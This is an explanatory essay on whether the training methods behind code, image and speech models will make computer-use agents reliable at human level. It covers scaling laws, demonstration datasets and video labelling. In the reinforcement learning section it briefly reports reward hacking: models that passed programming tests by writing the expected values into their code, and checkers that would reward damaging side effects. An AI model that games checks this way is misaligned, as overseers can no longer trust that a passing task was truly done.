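# Will the training methods behind code, image and voice models make AI reliable at using computers at human level?

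## What is computer use, and what exactly is being claimed?

In AI research, computer use means a model operating ordinary software through the interface made for people. The model receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, which another program passes on to the desktop. A computer-use agent is a model that runs in a loop, observing the computer, choosing an action and observing the result. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the Claude and GPT models, both sell this ability and built it with much the same training methods that taught their models to write code and read images. Some of the people who build these systems expect that more of the same training will produce agents that handle a computer as dependably as a person does, an expectation that combines several claims.

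### One cell in a spreadsheet

Suppose a sales sheet has 1,250 in cell B7 where it should have 1,520, and someone tells an agent to correct the cell and save the file. The model can reach the desktop only through a harness, the program that feeds it observations, offers it tools and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, describes a typical arrangement in which a Linux desktop runs in an isolated container with Firefox, the LibreOffice office suite and a few other programs. Claude can request 17 actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling or pressing a key combination.

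The model first requests a screenshot, which the harness captures and returns as an image. The model works out from the image that the spreadsheet is open and that cell B7 does hold 1,250. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) calls this stage reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate thoughts about the current and earlier screenshots before each action. The model then requests a left click at, say, (312, 268), which is 312 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 268 from the top. Researchers call this step grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen that an intended action refers to.

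The harness moves the pointer and clicks. The model then sends requests to type 1520, press Return, and press ctrl+s to save. LibreOffice may open a dialog box about whether to keep the file in its current format. The instruction didn't mention this box, so the model needs a new screenshot to detect it and another click to dismiss it. After a final screenshot, the model replies in plain text that the task is finished, and the harness stops because the reply contains no action request. The harness also stops after a fixed number of rounds (ten by default in Anthropic's sample code), which limits the cost if the agent gets stuck. The whole attempt, from the first screen to the last action, is called a rollout.

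These steps are simple, but they can still go wrong. Suppose the click lands twenty pixels low, on B8. Keystrokes go to whatever the last click selected, so 1520 overwrites the wrong cell and ctrl+s saves the mistake. The harness reports no error because every click and keystroke was carried out. Only a new look at the screen would reveal the mistake. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of everything else, because after a missed click the later steps fail too.

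The agent also sees the screen as a series of screenshots, so it misses any notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. *Developing a computer use model*, which Anthropic published when it first released computer use, compared this view to a flipbook.

### Other ways into the machine

An agent under screenshot-only control works only from images of the screen. Some software allows easier methods. Many programs expose an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, largely so that screen readers can serve blind users. The source code of a web page does a similar job. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the model receives a small web form as two items, a text box labeled "Name" and a button labeled "Create badge". The model refers to each item by an identifier, so it doesn't have to work out where the item is on the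 screen.

From the command line, an AI can run a few lines of Python that open the sales file, write 1520 into B7 and save it, without opening a spreadsheet window. An application programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that a program's makers have prepared for other programs to use. An online spreadsheet's API might accept a request that names the sheet, the cell and the new value. Neither method involves clicking on a screen, so the AI can't miss its target by twenty pixels.

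Commercial agents mix all of these. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude typically uses the screen tools alongside a command line and a text editor. OpenAI recommends that developers let GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, operate the interface by writing short scripts with code libraries that move the mouse or control a browser. It keeps individual clicks and keystrokes as an alternative. So a "computer use" score may be weak evidence of how well a model clicks, depending on what the harness allowed.

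Working from pixels is useful because a lot of software offers nothing else. An old accounting package may have no API and a useless accessibility tree, and a program running on a remote machine often reaches the user's screen only as an image. Even where an API exists, many people can't use it or need a long time to connect to it, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He called the screen "a universal interface". Anthropic's launch post similarly said that developers had until then built special tools for the model, which could now adapt to the tools people already have.

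### How developers train such a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model reads enormous collections of text, and often images, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI*, Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken explained that the model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens and gets credit according to the probability it gave the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is that probability, so it is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token and almost zero when it confidently predicts the right one. The signal is dense because every token in the text provides some. A model that has read LibreOffice manuals and thousands of forum complaints about spreadsheets knows a fair amount about spreadsheet cell B7 before it is shown a desktop,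 but it has not practised responding with a click.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies that practice through examples of the desired behaviour. For computer use, an example might consist of an instruction, a screenshot and the click a human made at that moment, and training raises the probability that the model produces the same click. This imitation works best in situations like those the humans recorded, and a model learns little about handling an unexpected dialog box from a recording in which everything goes smoothly.

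In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks and a program checks the outcome. For the sales sheet, the checker would open the saved file and compare B7 with 1520. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explained on the same podcast that software engineering improved so early because a program can check whether code compiles and passes its tests, while there is no equivalent check for a great essay. Desktop work falls somewhere in between, since a program can verify a saved number but can't as easily check a request like "make these slides look less cluttered".

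The method has two difficulties. First, the reward is sparse. A rollout of sixty actions may end in a single pass or fail, with nothing to show which action caused a failure. As Douglas pointed out, a model also has to succeed sometimes to have anything to learn from, but a pretrained model usually knows enough to get those first successes. Second, a checker rewards only what it measures. Douglas described models that passed programming tests by writing the expected values straight into their code. Similarly, a spreadsheet checker that looked only at B7 would give full marks to an agent that got B7 right but wiped column C.

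"Scaling" means increasing the inputs to training. Developers can make the model larger by giving it more adjustable numbers, add data, or use more compute, the total quantity of calculation that goes into training. Reinforcement learning adds another input, the number and variety of practice tasks, which are harder to obtain in large quantities. Compute comes from chips, and OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of them at its Texas site, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. To create practice tasks, someone has to prepare a working desktop, the files, an instruction and a checker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that now build such environments, some of which teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel.

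### From World of Bits to general models

Parts of this recipe are older than large language models. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform where agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that each site would behave the same way on every attempt. They trained agents to imitate the demonstrations and also used reinforcement learning, and the agents completed a range of the tasks. The researchers did not have a model already trained on a large part of the internet to build on.

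Anthropic released a public beta of computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. It had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill generalised. The product was still crude. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop jobs, and could not yet drag things with the mouse. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to browse photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

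OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web agent for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Its model combined the image understanding of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general model, with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. Operator handed control back to the user for steps such as entering login details. OpenAI said it didn't yet expect Operator to work reliably in all scenarios.

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with computer use built in. The model could write code to operate software and issue mouse and keyboard commands from screenshots. (Claude had been a general-purpose model from the start.) OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the world's best for computer use and lists among its uses filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software.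 At the launch, Forlini observed that having AI operate a computer was still not a mainstream part of how most people work on one.

### The claim and its parts

Amodei gave the fullest early statement of the claim in an interview with Lex Fridman, a few weeks after Anthropic's beta. Claude was then completing between 14% and 22% of the tasks on some benchmarks. Amodei said the aim was "human level reliability of 80, 90%" and guessed that models would be very reliable within about a year. Fridman asked whether the company could get there by continuing what it was already doing or would need something special for computer use. Amodei said he expected to double down on the techniques that had worked for code, image input and voice, and added, "I expect those same techniques will scale here as they have everywhere else". He also said that computer use isn't a fundamentally new capability and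 mostly lets the model apply abilities it already has.

There are three claims in this, and they can come apart.

One claim, about the methods, is that pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning will bring the same kind of steady improvement to computer use that they brought to code. This could be true even if skill at coding did not help a model use a computer. Companies would then have to collect large amounts of screen data and build many practice tasks, but the methods would still work.

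A separate claim is about transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If training on text and code also makes a model better at operating software, a shortage of screen data matters less. Without transfer, a model that programs very well may still click the wrong spreadsheet cell. Rising scores on desktop benchmarks alone can't show whether transfer occurs, because developers have usually been training the same models on code and screens at the same time.

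The last claim is that the resulting agents will be reliable and perform at human level. Even if the methods carry over and the skills transfer, progress might level off before that point. An agent could also match a person's average score but fail where no person would, and an employer would not call that reliable. Or agents might reach human-level reliability through a technique specific to computer use, in which case the prediction about performance would be right but the reasoning behind it would be wrong. Amodei's 80 or 90% is a share of benchmark tasks, and "human level" could reasonably mean something stricter.

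Others have made claims similar to Amodei's. Sholto Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that computer use was a little behind expectations but "well on track to be solved". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, from September 2026, has the boldest wording: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you."

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) said he would bet against a forecast, which he attributed to Douglas and Bricken, that reliable computer-use agents would arrive by the end of 2026. In *Computer Use*, the computer scientist Yu Su (2025) sees the task as a modern case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do without effort can be very hard for machines that excel at formal reasoning. The newsletter Understanding AI tested the agent Operator on a grocery order of 16 items. Operator took more than half an hour and needed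 help several times, while the reviewer took less than four minutes to do it alone.

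## Why expect methods from code, images and voice to work on screens?

Amodei argued that predicting the next token at larger and larger scale should work for computer use because it had already worked on several kinds of data with little in common. He knew this history first-hand as a co-author of OpenAI's papers on code and on images and video. Screenshots and clicks are easy to turn into tokens, but it is less obvious that a model that predicts those tokens well will also be good at finishing tasks.

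### Code, images and speech as tokens

Code needed the least conversion, because a program is already text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They kept GPT-3's vocabulary but added tokens for runs of spaces, which cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt at each. A smaller Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, while GPT-3 solved none. These scores are only of historical interest now, but they showed how much training on a large amount of code could improve a model that could barely program.

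Chen and colleagues found that starting from a model already trained on a great deal of English made training faster but gave no better final performance than starting from scratch, which weakens the hope that skill in text will carry over. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training stopped mattering.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues shrank about 100 million web pictures to sizes such as 32 by 32 pixels and wrote each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. A 32-by-32 picture becomes 3,072 tokens, which the model predicts one at a time. Video would have been far too long in this form, so a separate encoder compressed each frame to 256 tokens. The team also used a program to generate mathematics problems. They used nearly the same network, a transformer, for the pictures, video and mathematics.

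*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper receives sound as a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 80 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds, and only its output consists of text tokens. The researchers collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, compared with 5,140 hours in an earlier effort to pool existing speech datasets. Many of the transcripts were poor, and the team filtered out those that looked machine-made. Without being tuned for a particular benchmark, Whisper often competed with systems trained on that benchmark's own data. A later survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), cites this result as evidence that scale and diversity can replace careful curation.

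Speech recognition also gives reason for caution, because matching people on one test did not make models as accurate as people elsewhere. Amodei co-wrote the paper on Deep Speech 2, a 2015 system that matched human accuracy on a standard set of clear recordings of people reading aloud. He and his colleagues suspected there was little room left to improve on such speech. Over the next seven years, the best error rate on that set fell from 5.3% to 1.4%, against 5.8% for humans. Yet Radford and colleagues showed that models that matched a person on that set made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Whisper's broader training data closed most of that gap.

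More recently, researchers have trained single models on several kinds of data from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 such models and found no inherent advantage in attaching a separate image encoder. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models on text, video, captioned images and robot navigation. Their models answered questions about pictures better after training on 20 billion tokens of question-answering data plus 80 billion tokens of other data, even plain text, than after training on 100 billion tokens of question-answering data alone.

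Tong and colleagues' navigation experiment comes closest to computer use. They wrote a robot's movements as ordinary text and had the model predict the next camera view. A click at (312, 268) can be written as text in the same way. Navigation data needed to make up only about 1% of training, and larger shares added almost nothing. If the same is true for screens, developers could get by with a small amount of expensive specialised data. But the model predicted the consequences of movements, while a separate search procedure chose the movements. They also found that vision needs considerably more data than language as models grow, which matters for an agent that works from screenshots.

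### What a tenfold increase buys

Henighan and colleagues found that one formula fitted every kind of data they tried:

loss = floor + (constant / scale)^exponent

The loss is the prediction penalty from the previous section, −log *p*, averaged over tokens. Scale can be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. The floor is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, because some of the data is unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss, which a bigger training run can still remove. The constant is the scale at which this term equals 1, and the exponent sets how quickly it shrinks as scale grows.

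For video, the fitted floor was 0.95, the constant 0.000022 and the exponent 0.14, with compute measured in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is the work done in a day at a million billion calculations a second). At 1 petaflop-day, the reducible loss is 0.000022^0.14, or about 0.223, and the total loss is 1.173. At 10 petaflop-days, the reducible loss is 0.161 and the total is 1.111. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 28% of the remaining reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 140 times the compute.

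| Data | Exponent for compute | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.048 | 10% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% |

Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate a floor for text, so the 10% figure for text applies to the whole loss. Text has the smallest exponent in the table, yet scaling has brought the most visible gains there, so a small drop in loss can evidently improve a model a lot.

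Researchers still use this formula. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) applies the same floor-plus-power-law form to models that take in images directly. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) fits language and multimodal data separately, whereas earlier work combined both in a single loss. But the formula describes past training runs and is not guaranteed to hold far beyond them.

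### An early test on web pages

In 2022 Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind tried the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on a browser. Their paper, *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, uses MiniWoB++, a set of 104 small web tasks that grew out of World of Bits. An agent might have to click a button, log in or book a flight on a mock airline form, and a program scores the result. The World of Bits team had collected only 17 hours of human demonstrations, and agents trained only to imitate them solved 5% more tasks than random behaviour. Humphreys and colleagues suspected that the problem was the size of the dataset rather than the method, so they paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work.

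The agent received a small image of the page (165 by 220 pixels), a text version of the page's source and the instruction. It could move the mouse, click, scroll and press keys. To enter longer text, it could pick from a list of strings that came with the task, such as the departure city. Training gave equal weight to copying the human's action and earning the program's reward.

The agent's average score across the 104 tasks matched the human average, and on most tasks their scores were close. But the agent scored zero on a memory game, where it looked at the screen only about twice a second and missed some of the flashes, and zero on a task that involved deleting a file from a Unix terminal. On a task with moving targets, it scored 0.88 against 0.18 for the humans, who were probably struggling with network lag.

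The agent needed both imitation and reinforcement learning. With imitation alone, it scored 0.00 on both booking a flight and logging in. With both methods, it scored 0.87 and 1.00, while humans scored 0.87 and 0.96. Reinforcement learning alone also did much worse overall than the combination. The flight task has more than 1.9 billion possible variations, so an agent that starts with random clicks is very unlikely to find a reward. Adding demonstrations improved results up to the full dataset, but a thousandth of it, about six hours, gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone.

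The experiment also produced evidence that practice on one task helps with others. One agent that practised all 104 tasks learned much better than separate agents that practised one task each, even though each task got the same amount of practice either way. But the tasks all used miniature web pages in a similar style, and the agent had no pretrained language model (its vocabulary had 370 words), so the result can't show whether skill in text or code carries over to screens.

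The result also relied on the page source. Performance dropped by 75% when the researchers removed it, so this isn't a result about screenshot-only control. They had the compute for only one training run per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little. On whether the methods carry over to screens, I would say that they worked on toy web pages once someone paid for enough demonstrations.

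### Copying people at larger scale

Video games, which also involve watching a screen and pressing buttons, allow bigger tests of imitation. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues trained agents to copy expert programs at eight Atari games and at NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. Loss fell with compute along the same kind of curve as in text, and game scores rose as loss fell. In most of the Atari games, the agents reached the expert's score and levelled off there. In NetHack, the best agent scored 7,784, above the previous best of 4,504 for agents that learned only from recordings. But the program it copied averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve flattens out before reaching that score.

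Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, instead used 8.6 years of recorded human play from the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*. They also found power laws, both for predicting the next image and the player's next action. The law for actions was hard to see at modest compute when they split each image into hundreds of tokens, but it became clear when they gave the model one summary of each image.

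*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative study of ordinary apps. The researchers collected 15,283 demonstrations across 833 Android apps and measured how often a fine-tuned model chose the right next step. When the model was given only the overall goal, increasing the demonstrations from 1,000 to 10,000 raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% on tasks like those in training. On apps it had never seen, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 57.7%, a little over half the gain.

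Li and colleagues extended these trends to estimate how many demonstrations a model would need to complete 95% of five-step tasks. They got 2 million for familiar apps and tasks and 150 million for unfamiliar ones. The second figure is a rough guess, because it is about 10,000 times the size of their dataset and comes from one older model, PaLM 2S, that read text descriptions of the screen. But they did measure the difference between the two slopes, and it shows the same weakness that the speech systems had outside their own test set.

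Newer studies mostly find that more interface data still helps. In *Video2GUI* (2026), accuracy at finding items on screen rose from about 41% to 56.9% on one benchmark as pretraining on interface data grew from nothing to 200 billion tokens, with no clear levelling off. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) reports steady but smaller gains from data on how interfaces respond to actions, with a 32-billion-parameter model improving from 61.5% to 65.0%. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) finds that predictions of the next phone screen improve with more data, following a power law. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), which covers specialised scientific software, gains shrank as data grew and the smallest model largely stopped improving, but larger models continued to improve.

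The content of the data matters as well as the amount. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), a study of 849 trained models, finds that adding more apps raises the maximum performance a model can reach, while adding more tasks per app affects how quickly it approaches that maximum. Those agents called software tools rather than clicking on screens, but the pattern fits the Android results. *ScaleCUA* (2025) also finds that scores on interface benchmarks gradually declined as the share of general image and text data rose.

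### Where predicting and acting differ

Prediction loss is an average over tokens, but a single wrong token can make a task fail. The misplaced click in the sales sheet example would barely change the average, yet it ruins the file. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in code, where a standard measure of text overlap couldn't reliably distinguish working programs from broken ones.

Still, lower loss tends to go with greater success. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed the results of Tuyls and colleagues and found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and game score, in a setting where models never saw the same data twice. Those games award points frequently, whereas a desktop task often ends in a single pass or fail. Li and colleagues also note that an agent needs 99% accuracy per step to finish 95% of five-step tasks, if errors are independent and it can't recover from them.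 These difficulties make reliable agents harder to build but don't rule them out, and they mean that we can't predict from a loss curve when such agents will arrive.

Recordings leave out information that models need. Early versions of Whisper made up speakers' names because many transcripts included names that the model couldn't hear in the audio. Similarly, if an office worker corrects a spreadsheet after a phone call, a screen recording shows the correction but not the call that prompted it. In NetHack, Tuyls and colleagues lowered the loss by giving the model a longer history and a view of the player's inventory, both of which the expert program used. Ordinary screen videos also lack a record of keys and clicks. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes a workaround in which researchers train a second model on labelled recordings to infer the missing actions. Adding missing information, like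 collecting more recordings, mostly makes training more expensive. But if the reason for an action never appears on screen, more screen recordings won't supply it.

A harder problem for imitation is that an agent's mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) notes that researchers commonly cite this as the method's main limitation. One remedy, DAgger, has an expert demonstrate what to do in the situations the agent reaches, so an expert must be available. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, because the agent practises on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

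This could well rule out relying on imitation alone for messy, varied software, even though imitation was enough for most of the Atari games. It doesn't rule out the full recipe, which includes reinforcement learning, but it makes training more expensive because the agent has to operate real software and wait for it to respond.

Reinforcement learning in turn depends on the automatic checks that gave code its head start. The problems Chen and colleagues wrote had an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of them with one attempt, and 77.5% when it could make 100 attempts and use the tests to find one that worked. Making 100 attempts is practical for a short function, but not for emailing a client, who would receive every attempt.

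MiniWoB++ came with a scoring program for every task, and Humphreys and colleagues acknowledged that this let them avoid the problem of working out what people want. Most software has no such program. *Pixels to Play* describes a similar problem in games, where researchers have to modify each game to extract a reward and so usually train on only one. According to *HyMobileAgent* (2026), developers of interface agents have been moving from hand-labelled data to generated tasks with automatic checkers, but making those checkers reliable remains an open problem.

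For a task like the sales sheet, the lack of a ready-made test only adds work, because someone can write one. Where success is a matter of taste, this part of the argument may not hold. A person or another model can judge the result, but that is slower or less dependable than a unit test, and the success of reinforcement learning on code is weak evidence of how well it would work with such judgments.

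## Is there enough data of people using computers?

Codex was trained on code that programmers had already put on GitHub, and Whisper on audio that people had already transcribed. Billions of people use computers, but almost nobody records where they click.

### The case that the data is missing

Patel set out the objection in June 2025, giving three reasons to expect slow progress towards an agent that could do a small company's taxes. The agent would have to search through email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses and file the form.

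Patel argued that language models became good by training on an enormous amount of free text, that nothing comparable exists for computer use, and that models don't need noticeably less data than before. He quoted the company Mechanize, which asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. There wouldn't be nearly enough text, even with unlimited computing power.

He also argued that feedback would be slow. If a job takes two hours, the agent has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it got the job right, and images take more computing power to process than text. Finally, he noted that training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the OpenAI model that put the idea into practice. Patel expected computer use to be harder still, because the models would be working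 in a less familiar medium with much less data.

Patel admitted that he might be wrong. Text alone might already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work, or reinforcement learning might need very little data. Models that are good at front-end programming might also build millions of toy interfaces to practise on.

Yu Su's *Computer Use* explains the original Moravec's paradox by evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and at most two million to refine symbolic thought. That can't be the whole reason computers are hard for AI, since humans didn't evolve to use them either, and the essay adds other reasons. The screen shows only part of a program, and the agent has to work out the program's hidden rules. Every program also has its own quirks. For example, GitHub has "issues" where Jira has "tickets", and some shops let customers pay before they create an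 account while others require a login first. People also rely on context that they never write down, such as which brand of groceries to buy, and they know from experience how to file a reimbursement in their company's system.

Su adds that the internet mostly holds the finished products of work. A model can read a published paper, but not the searching and failed attempts that led to it. More recordings of people using computers would help with quirky interfaces and the process of work, but much less with unwritten preferences and know-how. Together, the two essays therefore raise an objection that is harder to answer than a shortage of recordings.

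### Recording people at work

The obvious way to get more data is to record people using computers. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected recordings of 22,625 desktop tasks in a dataset called AgentNet. A program ran in the background on people's own computers and saved the screen video, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. Participants chose their own tasks, mostly from a list of about 200 popular apps and websites, and were allowed to make mistakes. The average task took 18.6 steps.

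A raw recording contains thousands of events, so software merges keystrokes into text and mouse movements into clicks or drags. Each action then needs a screenshot from just before it happened. If that screenshot showed the moment of a click, the pointer would already be on its target, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. The team therefore used the last distinct frame before the mouse began to move.

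The recordings also lack the reasons for each action, so the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them afterwards. One component compared the screens before and after each action and flagged mistakes, which were skipped in training. Another wrote the reasoning leading up to the action, using a red marker that showed where the person had clicked. A model fine-tuned on about 27,000 demonstrations without this reasoning completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Adding the reasoning, earlier screenshots and general training data raised the score to 18.5% with about the same number of demonstrations. In a narrower comparison, replacing short reasoning with longer reasoning that included reflection on errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

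Claude wrote each of these thoughts to justify an action it had already seen, so the justification may not have been the person's reason. *CoT-Factory* (2026) finds the same gap beyond AgentNet, in datasets of people using websites and phones.

AgentNet was cheap to make, at about $32,000 in total, or roughly $1.40 a task. The recordings took six months and cost about $20,000, and the added reasoning cost the rest. At that price, the 2 million demonstrations that Li and colleagues estimated for familiar Android apps would cost about $2.8 million, and the 150 million they estimated for unfamiliar apps about $210 million. A large AI company could pay even the higher figure. Finding enough people would be harder, because at AgentNet's pace of ten tasks an hour, 150 million tasks would take 15 million hours.

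When Wang and colleagues increased the number of recorded Ubuntu demonstrations from 3,000 to 10,000, average performance rose by 72%. Adding recordings from Windows and macOS also improved results on Ubuntu. Their largest model scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired 2025 version of OSWorld, compared with 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had also learned from 8,000 attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's o3, so its score doesn't come from human recordings alone. The team notes that the people they recorded didn't always know the most efficient method, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script.

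Training on human recordings can make a model worse. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) found that further training on AgentNet lowered the OSWorld score of UI-TARS 7B, an existing computer-use model, from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. This result comes from the makers of a competing dataset, but the drop is large. Mismatched formats may be part of the reason. *ANCHOR* (2026) suggests that small amounts of new data can disrupt a model when they describe actions and reasoning differently from its earlier training data.

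For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded experts doing about 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source desktop programs, including the 3D editor Blender and the accounting package GnuCash. They kept continuous video at 30 frames a second because separate screenshots don't show the pointer's path or the screen's response between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can then add an average of 497 words of description, reasoning and reflection to each step.

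The whole collection lasts about 55 hours, and the average task takes 20 seconds. Nayak and colleagues describe it as more than 2.5 times the size of the largest open dataset, ScaleCUA, but that figure counts ScaleCUA's 2 million separate screenshots as if they were consecutive video frames. They tested existing models on the videos but didn't train one on them, so nobody yet knows how much the videos would improve an agent.

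In these tests, OpenCUA-32B, a model from Wang and colleagues, chose the right action in 86% of the steps that human reviewers checked. When the action involved pointing at something, it hit the right target only 52% of the time. So for professional software, the more urgent shortage may be of labelled screens. The same project has 56,000 screenshots with 3.6 million labelled elements. A small model trained on these scored 50.6% on OSWorld-Verified when o3 did the planning.

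### Working out the clicks from video

People have posted millions of software tutorials online, but these videos don't include a record of the clicks and keystrokes. Researchers recover them with a second model, called an inverse dynamics model, like the one *Pixels to Play* describes for games. It infers each action from the screen before and after it, which is much easier than predicting the next action from only the screen so far, as an ordinary agent does.

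Suppose a tutorial shows someone fixing the sales sheet. In one frame the pointer is over B7 but the selection box is around A1. A moment later the box is around B7, so the person must have clicked there. Then 1520 appears in the cell, so they typed it, and the selection box moves down to B8, so they probably pressed Return. Saving with ctrl+s is harder to spot because it may change only a small icon.

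To build such a model, researchers record people's screens together with a log of every click and keystroke. They train the model to reproduce the log from the frames before and after each action. The trained model then writes logs for unlabelled videos. The researchers train an agent on these videos and logs but hide the later frames, so the agent has to predict each action from what came before. OpenAI's Video PreTraining project used this method for Minecraft in 2022. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that a small amount of labelled play was enough to label a vast number of internet videos, from which an agent learned skills such as mining diamonds.

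*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) applied the method to YouTube software tutorials. One model, trained on 154 hours of logged recordings, found when each action happened and what kind it was. A second model worked out the details, such as click coordinates or typed text. GPT-5 then wrote a short reason for each step, using the narration from a minute before to a minute after. The narration is an advantage of tutorials, because it often explains what to do and why. This process turned 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps without hand labelling.

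The labels are rough, especially for the keyboard:

| Action | Share of actions the first model found | Share of the second model's labels that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Press a key | 8% | 36% |

The middle column comes from 23 hours of logged footage that the researchers kept out of training. For the last column, reviewers checked 500 labels on new tutorials, of which only 47 were key presses and 22 were drags. Overall, the first model found about 70% of actions, and reviewers accepted about 66% of the second model's labels. If both rates apply to the same videos, fewer than half of the actions in a video enter the training data with a correct label.

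Some ambiguity is unavoidable because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, several actions can produce similar outcomes. For example, pressing Enter and clicking OK may close a dialog box in the same way. Confusing the two probably does little damage, since an agent that learns either one will close the box, but a missed ctrl+s leaves the step of saving the file out of the demonstration.

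Even so, the rough labels were useful. Lu and colleagues started with a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that completed 4.5% of OSWorld tasks. Training on human demonstrations alone brought it to 9.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and training on the videos before the demonstrations brought it to 15.8%. With half the video data it reached 13.3%, so the first half added 4 points and the second half added 2.5. These are low scores from a small model, and they show that video helps but not that it's enough.

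In 2026 Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, tried the idea with more than a thousand times as much video. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company describes FDM-1, a model trained on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings. The company began with 40,000 hours that contractors had labelled. It doesn't give a price, but at AgentNet's rate of about $9 an hour, those hours would have cost about $360,000. The company's inverse dynamics model processes a long stretch of video at once and labels the actions it is most confident about first. This helps with actions such as copying, which often leaves no sign until the person pastes.

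FDM-1 then learned to predict the next key press or mouse movement directly from video, without building on a language model or writing out its reasoning. In the company's demonstrations, it makes a gear in Blender and finds a bug in a mock banking app. It also steers a real car with the arrow keys, after training on less than an hour of driving data.

In Standard Intelligence's own tests of mouse control and general interface tasks, training on the automatic labels gave better results than training on the contractors' recordings. On typing and verbal tasks, the model improved more slowly with the automatic labels, which Standard Intelligence attributes to errors in those labels. Lu and colleagues had the same problem with keyboards. Standard Intelligence had about 260 times as much labelled footage as they did, so more labelling alone may not fix it.

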